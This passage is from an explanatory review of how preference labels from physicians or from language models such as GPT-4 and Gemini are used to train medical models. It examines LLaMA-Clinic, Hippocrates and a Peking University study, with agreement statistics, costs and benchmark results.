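The simplest method performed best, and all the methods did far better than no preference training. Jin and colleagues had rejected single-answer scoring because it often gave similar answers identical scores. The two findings may be compatible, because a developer who builds pairs only from answers with different scores excludes the ties and keeps the clearer contrasts.

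The detailed guidelines, which a language model had written, did slightly more harm than good. Better guidelines might still help, and a team at Peking University has tried using physician-written rules to guide the labelling of medical dialogues.

He and colleagues also found a case in which choosing an annotator only by its accuracy on labelled pairs would have led to a worse model. On RewardBench, which tests how well a judge picks the better answer, a specialised reward model scored 94.3 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 84.0. Yet the model trained on scores from Llama outperformed the one trained on scores from the reward model by an average of 1.4 points.

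The choice of pairs mattered more than the labelling method. In a stepwise comparison, better labelling added 1.8 points and better pairs added 2.5. The best pairs either had two good answers, both scoring at least 8 out of 9, or had answers two or three points apart. Two good answers are probably also the slowest for a physician to compare.

AIR has no version trained on human labels, so its results can rank machine methods but can't show how any of them compares with human labeling. The gains also varied widely by benchmark. On two benchmarks where a language model judges the answers, the best method raised scores from 13.8 to 33.8 (ArenaHard) and from 12.5 to 26.8 (WildBench). On LiveBench, which has objectively correct answers, it raised them only from 24.3 to 26.4. Training on a language model's preferences seems especially good at producing answers that language models prefer, and a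 medical developer would want to know whether physicians prefer them too.

### LLaMA-Clinic

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, asked physicians for their preferences. They wanted a small model that a hospital could run on its own machines to turn a recorded conversation between doctor and patient into a clinical note. The model wrote the note's "Subjective" section, which covers the patient's complaint and history, and its "Assessment and Plan" section, which covers the doctor's reasoning and next steps.

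They started from Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and trained it in four stages:

| Stage | Material | Source of the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Hospital discharge summaries | None |
| SFT | Half of 1,358 dialogues | Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the notes to imitate |
| RLAIF, three rounds | The other half | Gemini's note always beat the model's own |
| RLHF, two rounds | 147 dialogues | Three internists chose the best and worst of three notes |

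Gemini had written most of the dialogues, 1,291 of them, from sample medical notes. The physicians on the team agreed on a standard format, and Gemini wrote reference notes to fit it. Wang and colleagues had first used the notes that came with the public dialogues. Medical experts had revised those notes, but the team found their style and quality too uneven. They also considered having physicians edit Gemini's notes but decided it would take too long.

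The RLAIF stage used a new method called DistillDirect. In each round, the current model writes a note for every dialogue. That note becomes the rejected answer, Gemini's reference note becomes the preferred one, and DPO trains the model on the pair. The updated model then writes new notes for the next round, so only the rejected notes are on-policy.

DistillDirect uses no human or machine annotator to compare the two notes. Wang and colleagues assumed that Gemini's was better and checked this by reading samples in each round. The assumption becomes less reliable as the smaller model improves, because a model that has nearly caught up with Gemini will sometimes write the better note. Lee and colleagues' method is also called RLAIF, but they used PaLM 2 to judge answers that other models had written, whereas Wang and colleagues used Gemini to write the answer that the smaller model should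 move towards.

DistillDirect made the notes more like Gemini's. Wang and colleagues measured word overlap with Gemini's notes on a scale from 0 to 1. For the model they chose to develop further, the "Assessment and Plan" score rose from 0.31 after SFT to 0.52 after three rounds of DistillDirect. Training was unstable at first, and scores sometimes collapsed from one round to the next until they lowered the learning rate. By this point, a physician on the team found the "Subjective" sections nearly indistinguishable from a clinician's, but the medical reasoning in "Assessment and Plan" still needed work.

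In the last stage, three internists read three notes at a time from the current model and picked their most and least favorite. They could also make small corrections to their favorite, such as fixing a wrong fact. They were told to judge whether the note matched the conversation and to ignore errors of medical knowledge if the information had come up in the conversation. The labels therefore depended more on the internists' sense of what makes a note usable than on their ability to spot medical errors.

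#### Costs and blinded ratings

Physician labelling took more time than any other step, which is why Wang and colleagues stopped after two rounds. Their main cost estimate, however, is for running the finished model, which would process a million notes for about $800, compared with $3,500 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. That saving comes from using a smaller model and doesn't depend on who labelled the training data.

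For the final test, the three internists who had given the preferences wrote their own notes for 40 new dialogues. Three other physicians then rated these alongside notes from LLaMA-Clinic and Gemini, without knowing the source of each note. They scored accuracy, completeness and "real-world readiness" from 1 to 5, assuming that a doctor would proofread the note before filing it.

LLaMA-Clinic's notes were acceptable or better on all three criteria in 90.4% of the individual evaluations. Their average score for readiness in "Assessment and Plan" was 4.2, compared with 4.1 for the physicians' notes, although another passage of the paper gives 4.1 and 4.0. LLaMA-Clinic scored slightly lower than the physicians on accuracy, and Gemini scored highest on all three criteria.

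A lead of 0.1 with three raters and no significance test is best read as a tie. The version published a year later, *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), reports the same score for both and a higher share of acceptable ratings, 92.8%.

#### Which feedback made the difference

The design can't separate the effect of Gemini's feedback from the effect of the physicians'. Every model in the blinded test was either Gemini or a LLaMA-Clinic model that had been through both stages. The test included no version that had stopped after DistillDirect or gone straight from SFT to the physicians' labels. The two stages also used different dialogues and different kinds of pairs, and the physicians' corrections added some rewriting to what was meant to be preference data.

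Two of the three internists noticed fewer invented details after the first round of training on their choices, which suggests that the physicians' labels may have helped. But the internists were judging a model they had just helped to train, and more rounds of DistillDirect might have had the same effect. A cleaner experiment would have Gemini and the physicians label the same sets of notes, train one copy of the same SFT model on each set of labels, and have blinded raters judge both models.

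### Where preference training helps in clinical work

Preference training is worth paying for only on tasks where it improves on SFT, whether people or language models supply the labels. The comparison by Savage and colleagues, which found a gain on medical exam questions but none in spotting urinary tract infections, also covered summarising and sorting patients' messages. For most of the tasks in the table below, they used the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result. Summaries were scored out of 5.

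| Task | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Llama 3: SFT, then DPO | Mistral: SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot a urinary tract infection | Physician's diagnosis | The other diagnosis | 0.98, 0.95 | 0.97, 0.97 |
| Send a message to a physician or a medical assistant | Physician's choice | The other option | 0.58, 0.74 | 0.52 or 0.58, 0.66 |
| Decide whether a message is urgent | Physician's choice | The other option | 0.79, 0.91 | 0.87, 0.85 |
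| Summarise a discharge note | GPT-4's summary | Llama 2 7B's summary | 4.21, 4.34 | 3.98, 4.08 |

The paper gives two figures for Mistral after SFT on the second task. DPO clearly helped both models choose who should answer a message, which takes more judgement than applying the simple rule for infections. It helped Llama, but not Mistral, judge urgency.

The preference pairs for sorting messages took almost no extra work to produce. One physician sorted 2,400 real messages from Stanford clinics, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones and those that needed no reply. Because there were only two options, the preferred answer determined the rejected one, so a preference pair took no more of the physician's time than an instruction example and contained no more information about the physician's judgment. The gain from DPO on these tasks must therefore have come from how the model trained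 on the physician's decisions, since both methods used the same decisions.

The main added cost was computing. On a single graphics processor, a thousand training steps on message-length text took about 20 minutes with SFT and 50 minutes with DPO. The same number of steps on summaries took about 50 minutes with SFT and 160 minutes with DPO. Even the longest of these runs would cost far less than an hour of a physician's time.

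The summary pairs resemble those in DistillDirect because the stronger model's text was assumed to be better than the weaker model's. GPT-4 also scored the results, so part of the improvement may only reflect a closer match to GPT-4's style. Hippocrates also used DPO, but two doctors checked GPT-4's labels.

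## Hippocrates, where GPT-4 labels were checked by two doctors

*Hippocrates* (Acikgoz, İnce and colleagues, 2024), a small academic project, made the most direct early case for using a language model's preference labels in place of physicians'. The team built medical models from two open 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral. GPT-4 labelled the preference pairs, and two doctors labelled 250 of them as a check. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors about as well as the two doctors agreed with each other. Acikgoz and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could mimic doctors' preferences, "potentially eliminating the need for costly doctor annotations".

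### Ready-made answers and a $120 bill

Acikgoz and colleagues warn that building a preference dataset can become "prohibitively expensive", because generating answers takes computing power and comparing them takes experts' time. They used existing answers instead of generating new ones, and avoided most of the expert work by having GPT-4 compare the answers.

The answers came from iCliniq-10k, a collection of roughly 10,000 patient questions from the online consultation site iCliniq. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) gathered it for *ChatDoctor* to test the model of the same name, which they had trained on about 100,000 conversations from a different site. Each question comes with a real doctor's reply, an answer from ChatGPT and an answer from ChatDoctor. Li and colleagues treated the doctor's reply as correct and scored the two models by how closely their answers matched its meaning. In the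 preference data, the doctor's reply was one of three candidates and could be labelled worse than a model's answer.

One patient had a heavy cold and a headache behind the right eye, and feared a brain tumour. The pain got worse when the patient coughed or bent over.

| Source | Length | Likely cause | Other content |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCliniq doctor | 95 words | Sinusitis | How a tumour headache would differ; the bare names of two scans |
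| ChatGPT | 155 words | Tension headache or migraine | When to seek urgent care; painkillers, rest and fluids |
| ChatDoctor | 65 words | Sinusitis | "No need to worry" about a tumour; an X-ray and decongestants |

A physician who cares most about the diagnosis would probably reject ChatGPT's answer, but one whose main concern is safety might choose it because it is the only answer that tells the patient which symptoms need urgent attention.

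GPT-4 read a question and two answers to it, then had to output "1" or "2" for the better answer, with no option for a tie. The prompt listed 11 criteria, adapted from those that medical professionals had used to assess Med-PaLM, Google's medical model. Six covered signs of correct or incorrect comprehension, recall and reasoning. The others were scientific consensus, possible harm, inappropriate content, missing content, and information that would be wrong for a particular group of patients. Zhongjing's developers had ranked their criteria, but the criteria in this prompt were unranked, so each annotator had to decide whether a missed diagnosis was worse than a missing warning.

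GPT-4 labelled 15,258 samples for $120, or about 0.8 cents each. At the $11.50 a pair used in the earlier illustration, physicians would have charged about $175,000. Having two doctors check 250 pairs would have cost $2,500 at $5 a reading, about 20 times the cost of all the GPT-4 labels.

Three answers to a question make three pairs, so 15,258 samples would be every pair from 5,086 questions. Hugging Face's *Medical QA Datasets* lists a public copy of the collection with about 7,320 rows. If Acikgoz and colleagues started from the same copy, they must have dropped many of the questions or many of the pairs.

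The price may be low partly because GPT-4 read each pair of answers only once. Lee and colleagues' estimate of six cents a label covered two readings of each pair, one in each order. Acikgoz and colleagues describe no second reading, and without one, any tendency of GPT-4 to favour the first or second answer would have biased the labels.

The annotators may also have known where each answer came from. Li and colleagues print four sets of answers in full. Two of ChatGPT's answers include a statement that they come from an AI language model, and two of ChatDoctor's include its name. Acikgoz and colleagues removed irrelevant text from the collection before labelling, and may have removed these phrases.

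### The check on 250 pairs

The two doctors worked from the same instructions as GPT-4. The table gives the published agreement figures, with approximate intervals added.

| Annotators compared | Raw agreement | Kappa | Approximate 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and doctor 1 | 68.9% | 0.376 | 0.26 to 0.49 |
| GPT-4 and doctor 2 | 83.6% | 0.672 | 0.58 to 0.76 |
| Doctor 1 and doctor 2 | 70.8% | 0.416 | 0.30 to 0.53 |

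The intervals use a standard approximation for the sampling error of kappa:

$$\text{SE}(\kappa) \approx \frac{1}{1-p_e}\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is 250, and the published figures imply a chance agreement $p_e$ of about 0.50 in every row. For the two doctors, the standard error is about 0.058, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of about 0.11 on either side. The margin for GPT-4 and doctor 1 is about 0.12.

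Acikgoz and colleagues call 0.376 "moderate agreement", although it falls in the "fair" band of the usual Landis–Koch scale. This is a small error, since the interval covers much of both bands. The sample is too small to tell whether GPT-4 agreed with doctor 1 any less than doctor 2 did.

With only two possible labels, either all three annotators agree on a pair or one disagrees with the other two. The three agreement rates correspond to about 172, 209 and 177 of the 250 pairs, which add up to 558. That sum counts each unanimous pair three times and every other pair once, so (558 − 250) / 2 = 154 pairs were unanimous. Subtracting 154 from each of the three counts gives the number of pairs on which the remaining annotator disagreed with the other two.

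| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| All three agreed | 154 |
| Doctor 1 stood alone | 55 |
| GPT-4 stood alone | 23 |
| Doctor 2 stood alone | 18 |

When the doctors agreed, GPT-4 gave the same label on 154 of 177 pairs, or 87%. When they disagreed, GPT-4 matched doctor 2 on 55 of 73 pairs. A split this uneven would be extremely unlikely if GPT-4 were equally likely to match either doctor. So doctor 1 really was the outlier more often than doctor 2 or GPT-4, either because doctor 1 made more mistakes or because GPT-4 and doctor 2 had something in common.

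### Accuracy if all errors are independent

Suppose first that doctor 1 simply made more mistakes. Acikgoz and colleagues did not estimate how accurate each annotator was, but their figures are enough to do so under two assumptions. Each pair has one right answer, and each annotator finds it with a fixed probability $a$, regardless of what the other two do. Two annotators then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

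$$P_{ij} = a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j)$$

It helps to replace each accuracy with $e = 2a - 1$, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. The equation then becomes

$$2P_{ij} - 1 = e_i e_j$$

The product of the $e$ values is 0.378 for GPT-4 and doctor 1, 0.672 for GPT-4 and doctor 2, and 0.416 for the two doctors. Multiplying the two products that involve GPT-4 and dividing by the doctors' product cancels everything except GPT-4's own value, squared:

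$$e_{\text{GPT-4}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.378 \times 0.672}{0.416}} \approx 0.78, \qquad a_{\text{GPT-4}} = \frac{1 + 0.78}{2} \approx 0.89$$

The same steps give accuracies of about 74% for doctor 1 and 93% for doctor 2. As a check, annotators with accuracies of 89% and 93% would agree on 0.89 × 0.93 + 0.11 × 0.07 = 84% of pairs, which matches the observed agreement between GPT-4 and doctor 2.

*Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses this formula to estimate the accuracy of noisy label sources without the correct labels. This approach is known as the triplet method. Its main conditions, given in *Embroid* (2023), are that the sources' errors are independent and that each source does better than chance.

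With 250 pairs, each of the three accuracies has a margin of error of about six percentage points. That is too wide to tell whether GPT-4 or doctor 2 was more accurate, but doctor 1 comes out clearly less accurate than both. If the assumptions hold, GPT-4 was a better annotator than one of the two doctors, which would make the case for replacing doctors stronger than Acikgoz and colleagues claimed.

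But there are three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies, so the equations fit perfectly whether or not the errors are independent. The agreement rates therefore can't be used to test that assumption.

### How a shared taste produces the same figures

Suppose instead that GPT-4 and doctor 2 both like long, well-organised answers, while doctor 1 looks mainly at the diagnosis. On the headache question, GPT-4 and doctor 2 would choose ChatGPT's answer over ChatDoctor's, and doctor 1 would disagree. The independent-error calculation would count that disagreement as evidence against doctor 1, even if sinusitis was the correct diagnosis.

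How much this matters depends on who was right in the 55 pairs where doctor 1 disagreed with both GPT-4 and doctor 2. The next table is based on the simplifying assumption that the majority label was right in all other pairs, including those where all three agreed.

| Who was right on the 55 pairs | GPT-4's accuracy | Doctor 1's accuracy | Doctor 2's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and doctor 2, every time | 91% | 78% | 93% |
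| Each side, half the time | 80% | 89% | 82% |
| Doctor 1, every time | 69% | 100% | 71% |

All three rows fit the same agreement rates and kappas. (The top row differs slightly from the independent-error results because the formula allows for two annotators making the same mistake by coincidence.) The bottom row is extreme, but the middle one isn't. If GPT-4 and doctor 2 shared a mistake on 11% of the sample, doctor 1 would be the best annotator of the three. Some of the 55 pairs may also have had no right answer, and annotators who disagreed on those would have differed only in their priorities.

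Panels of language models used as judges have a similar problem. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) argues that these judges make correlated errors because they share preferences for length or style, so a majority vote may help little or even amplify a mistake. *VoirDire* (2026) likewise notes that adding judges reduces individual noise but doesn't necessarily remove shared bias. A preference is harder to notice when a model shares it with a doctor, because the doctor's label is meant to check the model's.

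GPT-4 may also have been biased towards ChatGPT's answers, since both models come from the same company and language models sometimes favour answers from related models. If Hippocrates used all three pairs from each question, ChatGPT wrote one of the answers in two thirds of the pairs. Counting how often each source won would have been a simple way to look for this bias, but Hippocrates doesn't report a count.

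Even a strong preference for ChatGPT would be hard to interpret, because physicians often prefer model-written answers too. Brooks, Blankson and colleagues surveyed 52 physicians between March and May 2025 for *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* (2026). They took patients' questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians reply, and gave them unchanged to GPT-4 and Meta AI. For each of three questions, each participant ranked three unlabelled answers, one from each model and one from a forum physician. GPT-4's answer ranked above the forum physician's in 118 of 150 comparisons (79%). The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.63 for GPT-4, 1.83 for Meta AI and 2.53 for the forum physicians.

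So when GPT-4 picked ChatGPT's answer over an iCliniq doctor's, it may often have made the same choice as most physicians would. But GPT-4 and physicians may share a taste for polished text. Brooks and colleagues suggest that the models' answers may have won because they were more fluent, better organised and better formatted than replies written for a forum. Participants gave a single overall ranking, and some may have put clarity ahead of accuracy. The sample was also small, and more than half of the participants had practised for less than five years. The survey makes it quite plausible that physicians like polished text, but it doesn't establish that the polished answers were medically better.

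A more informative check would be to plant a medical error in the better-written answer of each pair and see which annotators notice it. Each pair would then have a known correct choice, so an annotator too easily impressed by good writing would score badly even if a second annotator shared the weakness.

### From two doctors to none

Acikgoz and colleagues say that the check put GPT-4's performance "firmly within the range of human expert variability". But two doctors give only one measure of how much doctors vary, which is too few to establish a range. GPT-4's agreement with doctor 1 was slightly below the doctors' agreement with each other, and its agreement with doctor 2 was well above it. A third doctor might have agreed with doctor 1 on 60% of pairs or on 90%, and those results would lead to quite different conclusions about GPT-4.

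In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned this kind of comparison into a formal test. The test leaves out each human annotator in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators as well as the excluded person does. Because experts are expensive, Calderon and colleagues suggest letting the model fall up to 20 percentage points short of an expert. To pass, the model must be inside that margin by a statistically significant amount for at least half of the annotators.

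The counts from the 250 pairs are enough to run the test on GPT-4:

| Doctor left out | GPT-4 at least as good as the doctor | Doctor at least as good as GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 91% of pairs | 78% of pairs |
| Doctor 2 | 91% of pairs | 93% of pairs |

Ties count for both sides, so the rows add up to more than 100%. GPT-4 is 13 points ahead of doctor 1 and 2 points behind doctor 2. It would pass comfortably, because the 2-point gap is far inside the margin even after allowing for sampling error.

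That supports Acikgoz and colleagues, but Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three human annotators, because two can't provide a consensus to compare the model with. When the test leaves out doctor 1, it uses doctor 2's label as the standard for every pair. If GPT-4 and doctor 2 both overrate polished answers, that shared bias raises GPT-4's score.

Adding doctors would help only if they didn't all have the same weakness. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to datasets in which different people label different items. The paper tries this version on simulated annotators that share a bias with the model, and describes such a bias as a limitation of every test that relies on human labels.

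Their method takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks that agreement within the group doesn't fall by more than a small amount. A pass therefore justifies using the model as one of three annotators, but GPT-4 labelled the 15,258 samples alone. A single annotator's preference for long answers can affect every label, whereas one physician's affects only a fraction of them when many share the work. Acikgoz and colleagues nonetheless call the collection a "medical doctor preference dataset".

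Success on patient questions is also weak evidence of success on other tasks. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) when each model used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets. Results depended heavily on the task, with every model passing on restaurant reviews and none on persuasion.

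Results can even differ between criteria within one medical task. Calderon and colleagues had models from 2024 score features of skin lesions in photographs. All the models passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. GPT-4's label of "1" or "2" combines 11 criteria, so it could hide a similar weakness on some of them.

Agreement rates also give every disagreement the same weight. Another iCliniq patient, with a history of retinal detachments, woke from a nap in a jungle with blurred vision in one eye. The iCliniq doctor told the patient to rush to an emergency department. ChatDoctor recommended seeing an ophthalmologist "soon" and having laser surgery or another operation if needed. Preferring ChatDoctor's answer could teach a model to understate an emergency, which matters much more than a disagreement about tone. GPT-4 differed from doctor 2 on 41 pairs,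 and the published figures don't show how many of those disagreements were dangerous.

Three physicians could do a better check by reading 100 pairs, which would cost $1,500 at the illustration's rate. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough. For a medical dataset, it would make sense to include some pairs chosen because one answer is unsafe, since a random sample may contain very few.

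### What the labels did to exam scores

Acikgoz and colleagues used the labels to train both models with DPO, after further pretraining on medical text and SFT. They tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy fell slightly for both models.

| Test and number of questions | Llama 2: before, after DPO | Mistral: before, after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, Indian entrance exams (4,183) | 54.3%, 54.4% | 51.5%, 49.3% |
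| MedQA, US licensing exams (1,273) | 50.6%, 50.4% | 60.9%, 57.3% |
| PubMedQA, research abstracts (1,000) | 74.7%, 74.8% | 76.5%, 77.3% |
| US licensing exam, step 1 (94) | 46.8%, 46.8% | 55.3%, 56.4% |
| US licensing exam, step 2 (109) | 41.3%, 39.5% | 65.1%, 62.4% |
| US licensing exam, step 3 (122) | 50.0%, 49.2% | 57.4%, 54.9% |
| Average | 53.0%, 52.5% | 61.1%, 59.6% |

Llama 2's average score barely fell. The average gives each test equal weight, so most of the drop comes from three questions on two of the smallest tests. Mistral's result is harder to dismiss, because it gave about 90 fewer correct answers on MedMCQA and 46 fewer on MedQA, the two largest tests.

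Acikgoz and colleagues did not use DPO in the models they chose as their best. The Llama version had further pretraining and SFT, while the Mistral version had only SFT and averaged 61.6%. Neither was trained on GPT-4's preference labels, so the project's good exam results are not evidence that the labels were useful.

Nor do the falling scores show that the labels were bad. The test software does not ask the model to write an answer. It calculates how probable the model considers each option and counts the most probable one as its choice:

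$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \text{options}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Suppose DPO taught a model to warn headache patients about vision changes and to stop telling them not to worry. Its answers would be safer, but it could still rank the four options the same way on a MedMCQA question about which nerve supplies a muscle in the palate. A model could also get worse at talking to patients without its exam score falling.

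DPO can raise exam scores when the preference pairs resemble exam questions. Savage and colleagues got a clear gain by using wrong multiple-choice options as the rejected answers. Acikgoz and colleagues, by contrast, used SFT data that came largely from exam questions, and their best Mistral model trained on 10,178 questions from MedQA. Their DPO pairs then moved the models towards conversations with patients. Some loss of exam accuracy would not be surprising after that change, whoever chose the labels.

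Both models improved on PubMedQA, but Llama 2 answered only one more question in a thousand correctly, and Mistral eight more. These gains are too small to support the related explanation that Acikgoz and colleagues offer, which is that PubMedQA's questions follow a long abstract, much as iCliniq's follow a long description of symptoms.

Acikgoz and colleagues did not have doctors compare the models' answers before and after DPO, and they did not train a version on doctors' labels. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-4's labels helped or whether doctors' labels would have done better.

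The researchers ask whether pairs of answers from their own models would have worked better. The evidence about on-policy data suggests they might have, since none of the iCliniq answers came from the models being trained. Generating those answers with two 7-billion-parameter models would have cost very little compared with a doctor's time.

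## Peking University's comparison of three ways to label medical dialogues

In *Exploring LLM-based Data Annotation Strategies for Medical Dialogue Preference Alignment*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at Peking University held that GPT-4's preferences differ markedly from physicians', whereas Acikgoz and colleagues had concluded earlier that year that GPT-4 could mimic them. The Peking University team looked for ways to correct GPT-4's labels without hiring more experts. They labelled the same pairs by three methods, trained a model on each set of labels and tested the models on simulated patients.

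The task also differed. Each iCliniq patient asked one question and got one answer, whereas a consultation runs over several turns, and the best next reply may be a question. A model that answers immediately can sound helpful but miss an important symptom.

### 4,000 unfinished consultations

Dou and colleagues took 4,000 online consultations between Chinese doctors and patients and cut each off at a random point. One candidate reply was the doctor's next message. ChatGPT wrote the other by continuing the conversation in the style of a doctor from an unrelated dialogue, which made the two replies less alike. The researchers also kept three rounds of conversation after each reply, so that a labeller could see how the conversation developed. The doctors' replies were not quite in their own words, because another team had already used ChatGPT to rewrite that part of the dataset.

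The researchers used Baichuan2-7B, an open Chinese model from 2023, as their main model. They trained it first with SFT on medical dialogues and exam questions, then with DPO on one of the three sets of labels. They repeated the experiment with a second open model, Qwen-7B.

### Direct ranking, flowchart scoring and agents

In direct ranking, GPT-4 reads the conversation so far and the two replies, then picks the better one or rates them equal. The prompt contains no criteria and none of the later turns. The researchers dropped the ties.

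Flowchart scoring judges replies against written rules, an idea borrowed from Constitutional AI. The rules come from a flowchart that draws on doctors' expertise to show how an outpatient consultation should go. The doctor collects information, gives a diagnosis or recommends tests, and then explains the treatment. Three rules cover these goals and three cover how the doctor should pursue them. GPT-4 scores a reply on each rule as 0 (not followed), 1 (partly followed) or 2 (fully followed), guided by five worked examples per rule.

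The weights make a later step count for little if the doctor has skipped an earlier one. For a goal $r$, the rule can be written as

$$s = \sum_r w_r\, s_r, \qquad w_r = 0.1^{\,m_r} \times 0.8^{\,n_r}$$

Here $s_r$ is the score on rule $r$, $m_r$ is the number of earlier goals the doctor has failed, and $n_r$ is the number of failed rules of conduct that apply to this goal. *Integrating Physician Diagnostic Logic into Large Language Models* (2024), the earlier, shorter version of the work, gives the rules of conduct themselves a fixed weight of 0.1.

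Take an invented patient who writes, "My stomach has hurt for three days." One reply asks where the pain is, whether it has moved and whether there is any fever. The other says it is probably a stomach bug and recommends light food and plenty of water. GPT-4 might score them like this:

| Rule | Asking reply: score × weight | Advising reply: score × weight |
|---|---|---|
| A. Check the patient's condition before diagnosing | 2 × 1 | 0 × 0.8 |
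| B. Name the disease or the tests needed | 0 × 0.8 | 1 × 0.08 |
| C. Explain the treatment options | 0 × 0.08 | 2 × 0.08 |
| D. Give reasons for the diagnosis and treatment | 0 × 0.1 | 1 × 0.1 |
| E. Don't evade the patient's questions | 2 × 0.1 | 2 × 0.1 |
| F. Actively seek information | 2 × 0.1 | 0 × 0.1 |
| Weighted total | 2.40 | 0.54 |

Both replies would score 6 without weights, but the weights make the asking reply win easily because the advising reply gets almost no credit for a diagnosis and treatment based on no information. The advising reply's weight on rule B is 0.08, which is 0.1 for failing rule A multiplied by 0.8 for failing rule F.

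The later turns then add to each total, with a discount:

$$s' = s + \sum_{i=1}^{n} d^{\,i} s_i$$

The earlier version sets $d$ at 0.65. Suppose the patient answers the questions, and in the next turn the doctor suspects appendicitis, explains why and recommends an ultrasound. That turn might score 4.6, which adds 2.99. If the doctor who gave advice goes on to list suitable foods and scores another 0.54, that adds 0.35. The final scores are 5.39 for the doctor who asked questions and 0.89 for the one who gave advice. Dou and colleagues discarded pairs whose scores differed by less than 1, so they would have kept this one.

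Scoring two replies on six rules over three turns takes 36 judgements, compared with one for direct ranking. At Hippocrates's price of 0.8 cents per label, scoring 4,000 pairs would cost about $1,150, and the longer prompts here would raise that. Physicians' labels would still cost much more.

The agent method does away with the fixed flowchart. The agents are GPT-4 with different prompts:

1. A planner reads the patient's opening message and writes a plan for the whole consultation.
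2. It then reads the conversation so far and works out which steps remain.
3. A ranker chooses the reply that fits those steps better, or calls the two equivalent.
4. If they are equivalent, a "rethinker" writes a new reply. The new reply counts as better than both of the old ones, which makes two pairs, and GPT-4 ranks the two old replies directly to make a third.

The last step is a large part of the method, because the ranker labelled about 60% of the pairs equivalent. In most of these pairs, neither reply fitted the plan. The planner set out a thorough examination, while real doctors often skip steps to save time.

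### Seventy-two simulated patients

Medical schools test students with actors who have learned a patient's history and reveal it only when asked. Dou and colleagues built a version of this test from 72 cases in a Chinese textbook, covering internal medicine, surgery, gynaecology, paediatrics and psychiatry. GPT-4 played the patient and was instructed to volunteer nothing. For each question from the model being tested, software found the four most relevant passages in the case file and the actor's script, and GPT-4 answered in no more than two sentences. If the model asked no question, the patient asked what the disease was and how to treat it.

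Each conversation ran for at most five rounds, and two physicians then independently marked it against a checklist. On average, a case had 7.3 key symptoms or points of history, 2.8 tests and 1.7 diagnoses. A model that offered four or more diagnoses at once failed the diagnosis part. The scores are the average percentage of checklist items the model covered.

| Training | Symptoms: Baichuan2, Qwen | Tests: Baichuan2, Qwen | Diagnosis: Baichuan2, Qwen |
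|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 10.8, 15.9 | 26.3, 30.1 | 39.1, 33.8 |
| Direct ranking | 6.6, 14.5 | 42.2, 41.1 | 44.2, 47.9 |
| Flowchart scoring | 24.1, 25.9 | 41.1, 44.1 | 56.7, 54.4 |
| Agents | 32.1, 40.3 | 58.6, 57.2 | 67.5, 63.7 |

Direct ranking made Baichuan2 recommend more tests but ask about even fewer symptoms. The other two methods improved all three scores, but even the agent-trained Baichuan2 asked about only two or three of the seven symptoms on a typical checklist.

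With 72 cases, a diagnosis score near 50% has a standard error of up to 6 points. The 5-point gain from direct ranking could therefore be due to chance, and the flowchart's 12.5-point lead over direct ranking is not conclusive by itself. The flowchart also leads with Qwen, but by a smaller margin of 6.5 points. For both models, the agent method's lead over direct ranking is larger than the flowchart's.

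One sample conversation shows the kind of improvement the researchers wanted. A 22-year-old woman reported abdominal pain that had moved. The SFT model suggested pelvic inflammatory disease and, when she later supplied ultrasound and blood test results, told her to have a doctor interpret them. The flowchart-trained model asked where the pain was, suggested appendicitis and recommended the right tests. When she mentioned a mass on the ultrasound, it said she might have an abscess around the appendix and suggested surgery.

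The diagnosis score also penalizes refusing to diagnose. DISC-MedLLM, another Chinese medical model, scored 41.3, but it avoided giving a diagnosis in 20.9% of cases. Where it did give one, it scored 54.1 and the flowchart-trained model scored 56.6 on the same cases, so most of the gap between the two models came from the refusals. A refusal may be unhelpful, but it is less dangerous than a confident mistake, and both are scored the same way.

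The ranking of the methods changed on real conversations. Dou and colleagues had GPT-4 judge how fully the models' replies covered what real doctors had said, on a scale from 0 (fully) to 2 (not at all). On IMCS, a set of multi-turn consultations, the SFT version of Baichuan2 scored 1.71, compared with 1.60 for flowchart scoring, 1.47 for direct ranking and 1.39 for the agent method. The researchers attribute the change in ranking to the flowchart's rigidity. Direct ranking may also have benefited from longer replies, since the measure doesn't penalise extra content.

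### Why direct ranking discouraged questions

The labels themselves explain much of what happened. This is how often each kind of reply won:

| Labelling method | Doctor's reply | ChatGPT's reply | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | 31.6% | 59.3% | 8.4% |
| Flowchart scoring | 32.7% | 27.3% | 40.0% |
| Agents, before rewriting | 13.1% | 22.1% | 64.8% |

ChatGPT's replies tended to give advice and wait for the patient to speak, while the doctors asked more questions. ChatGPT's replies won almost two thirds of the pairs that weren't ties under direct ranking. The model trained on these labels learned to recommend tests and treatments and to stop asking questions.

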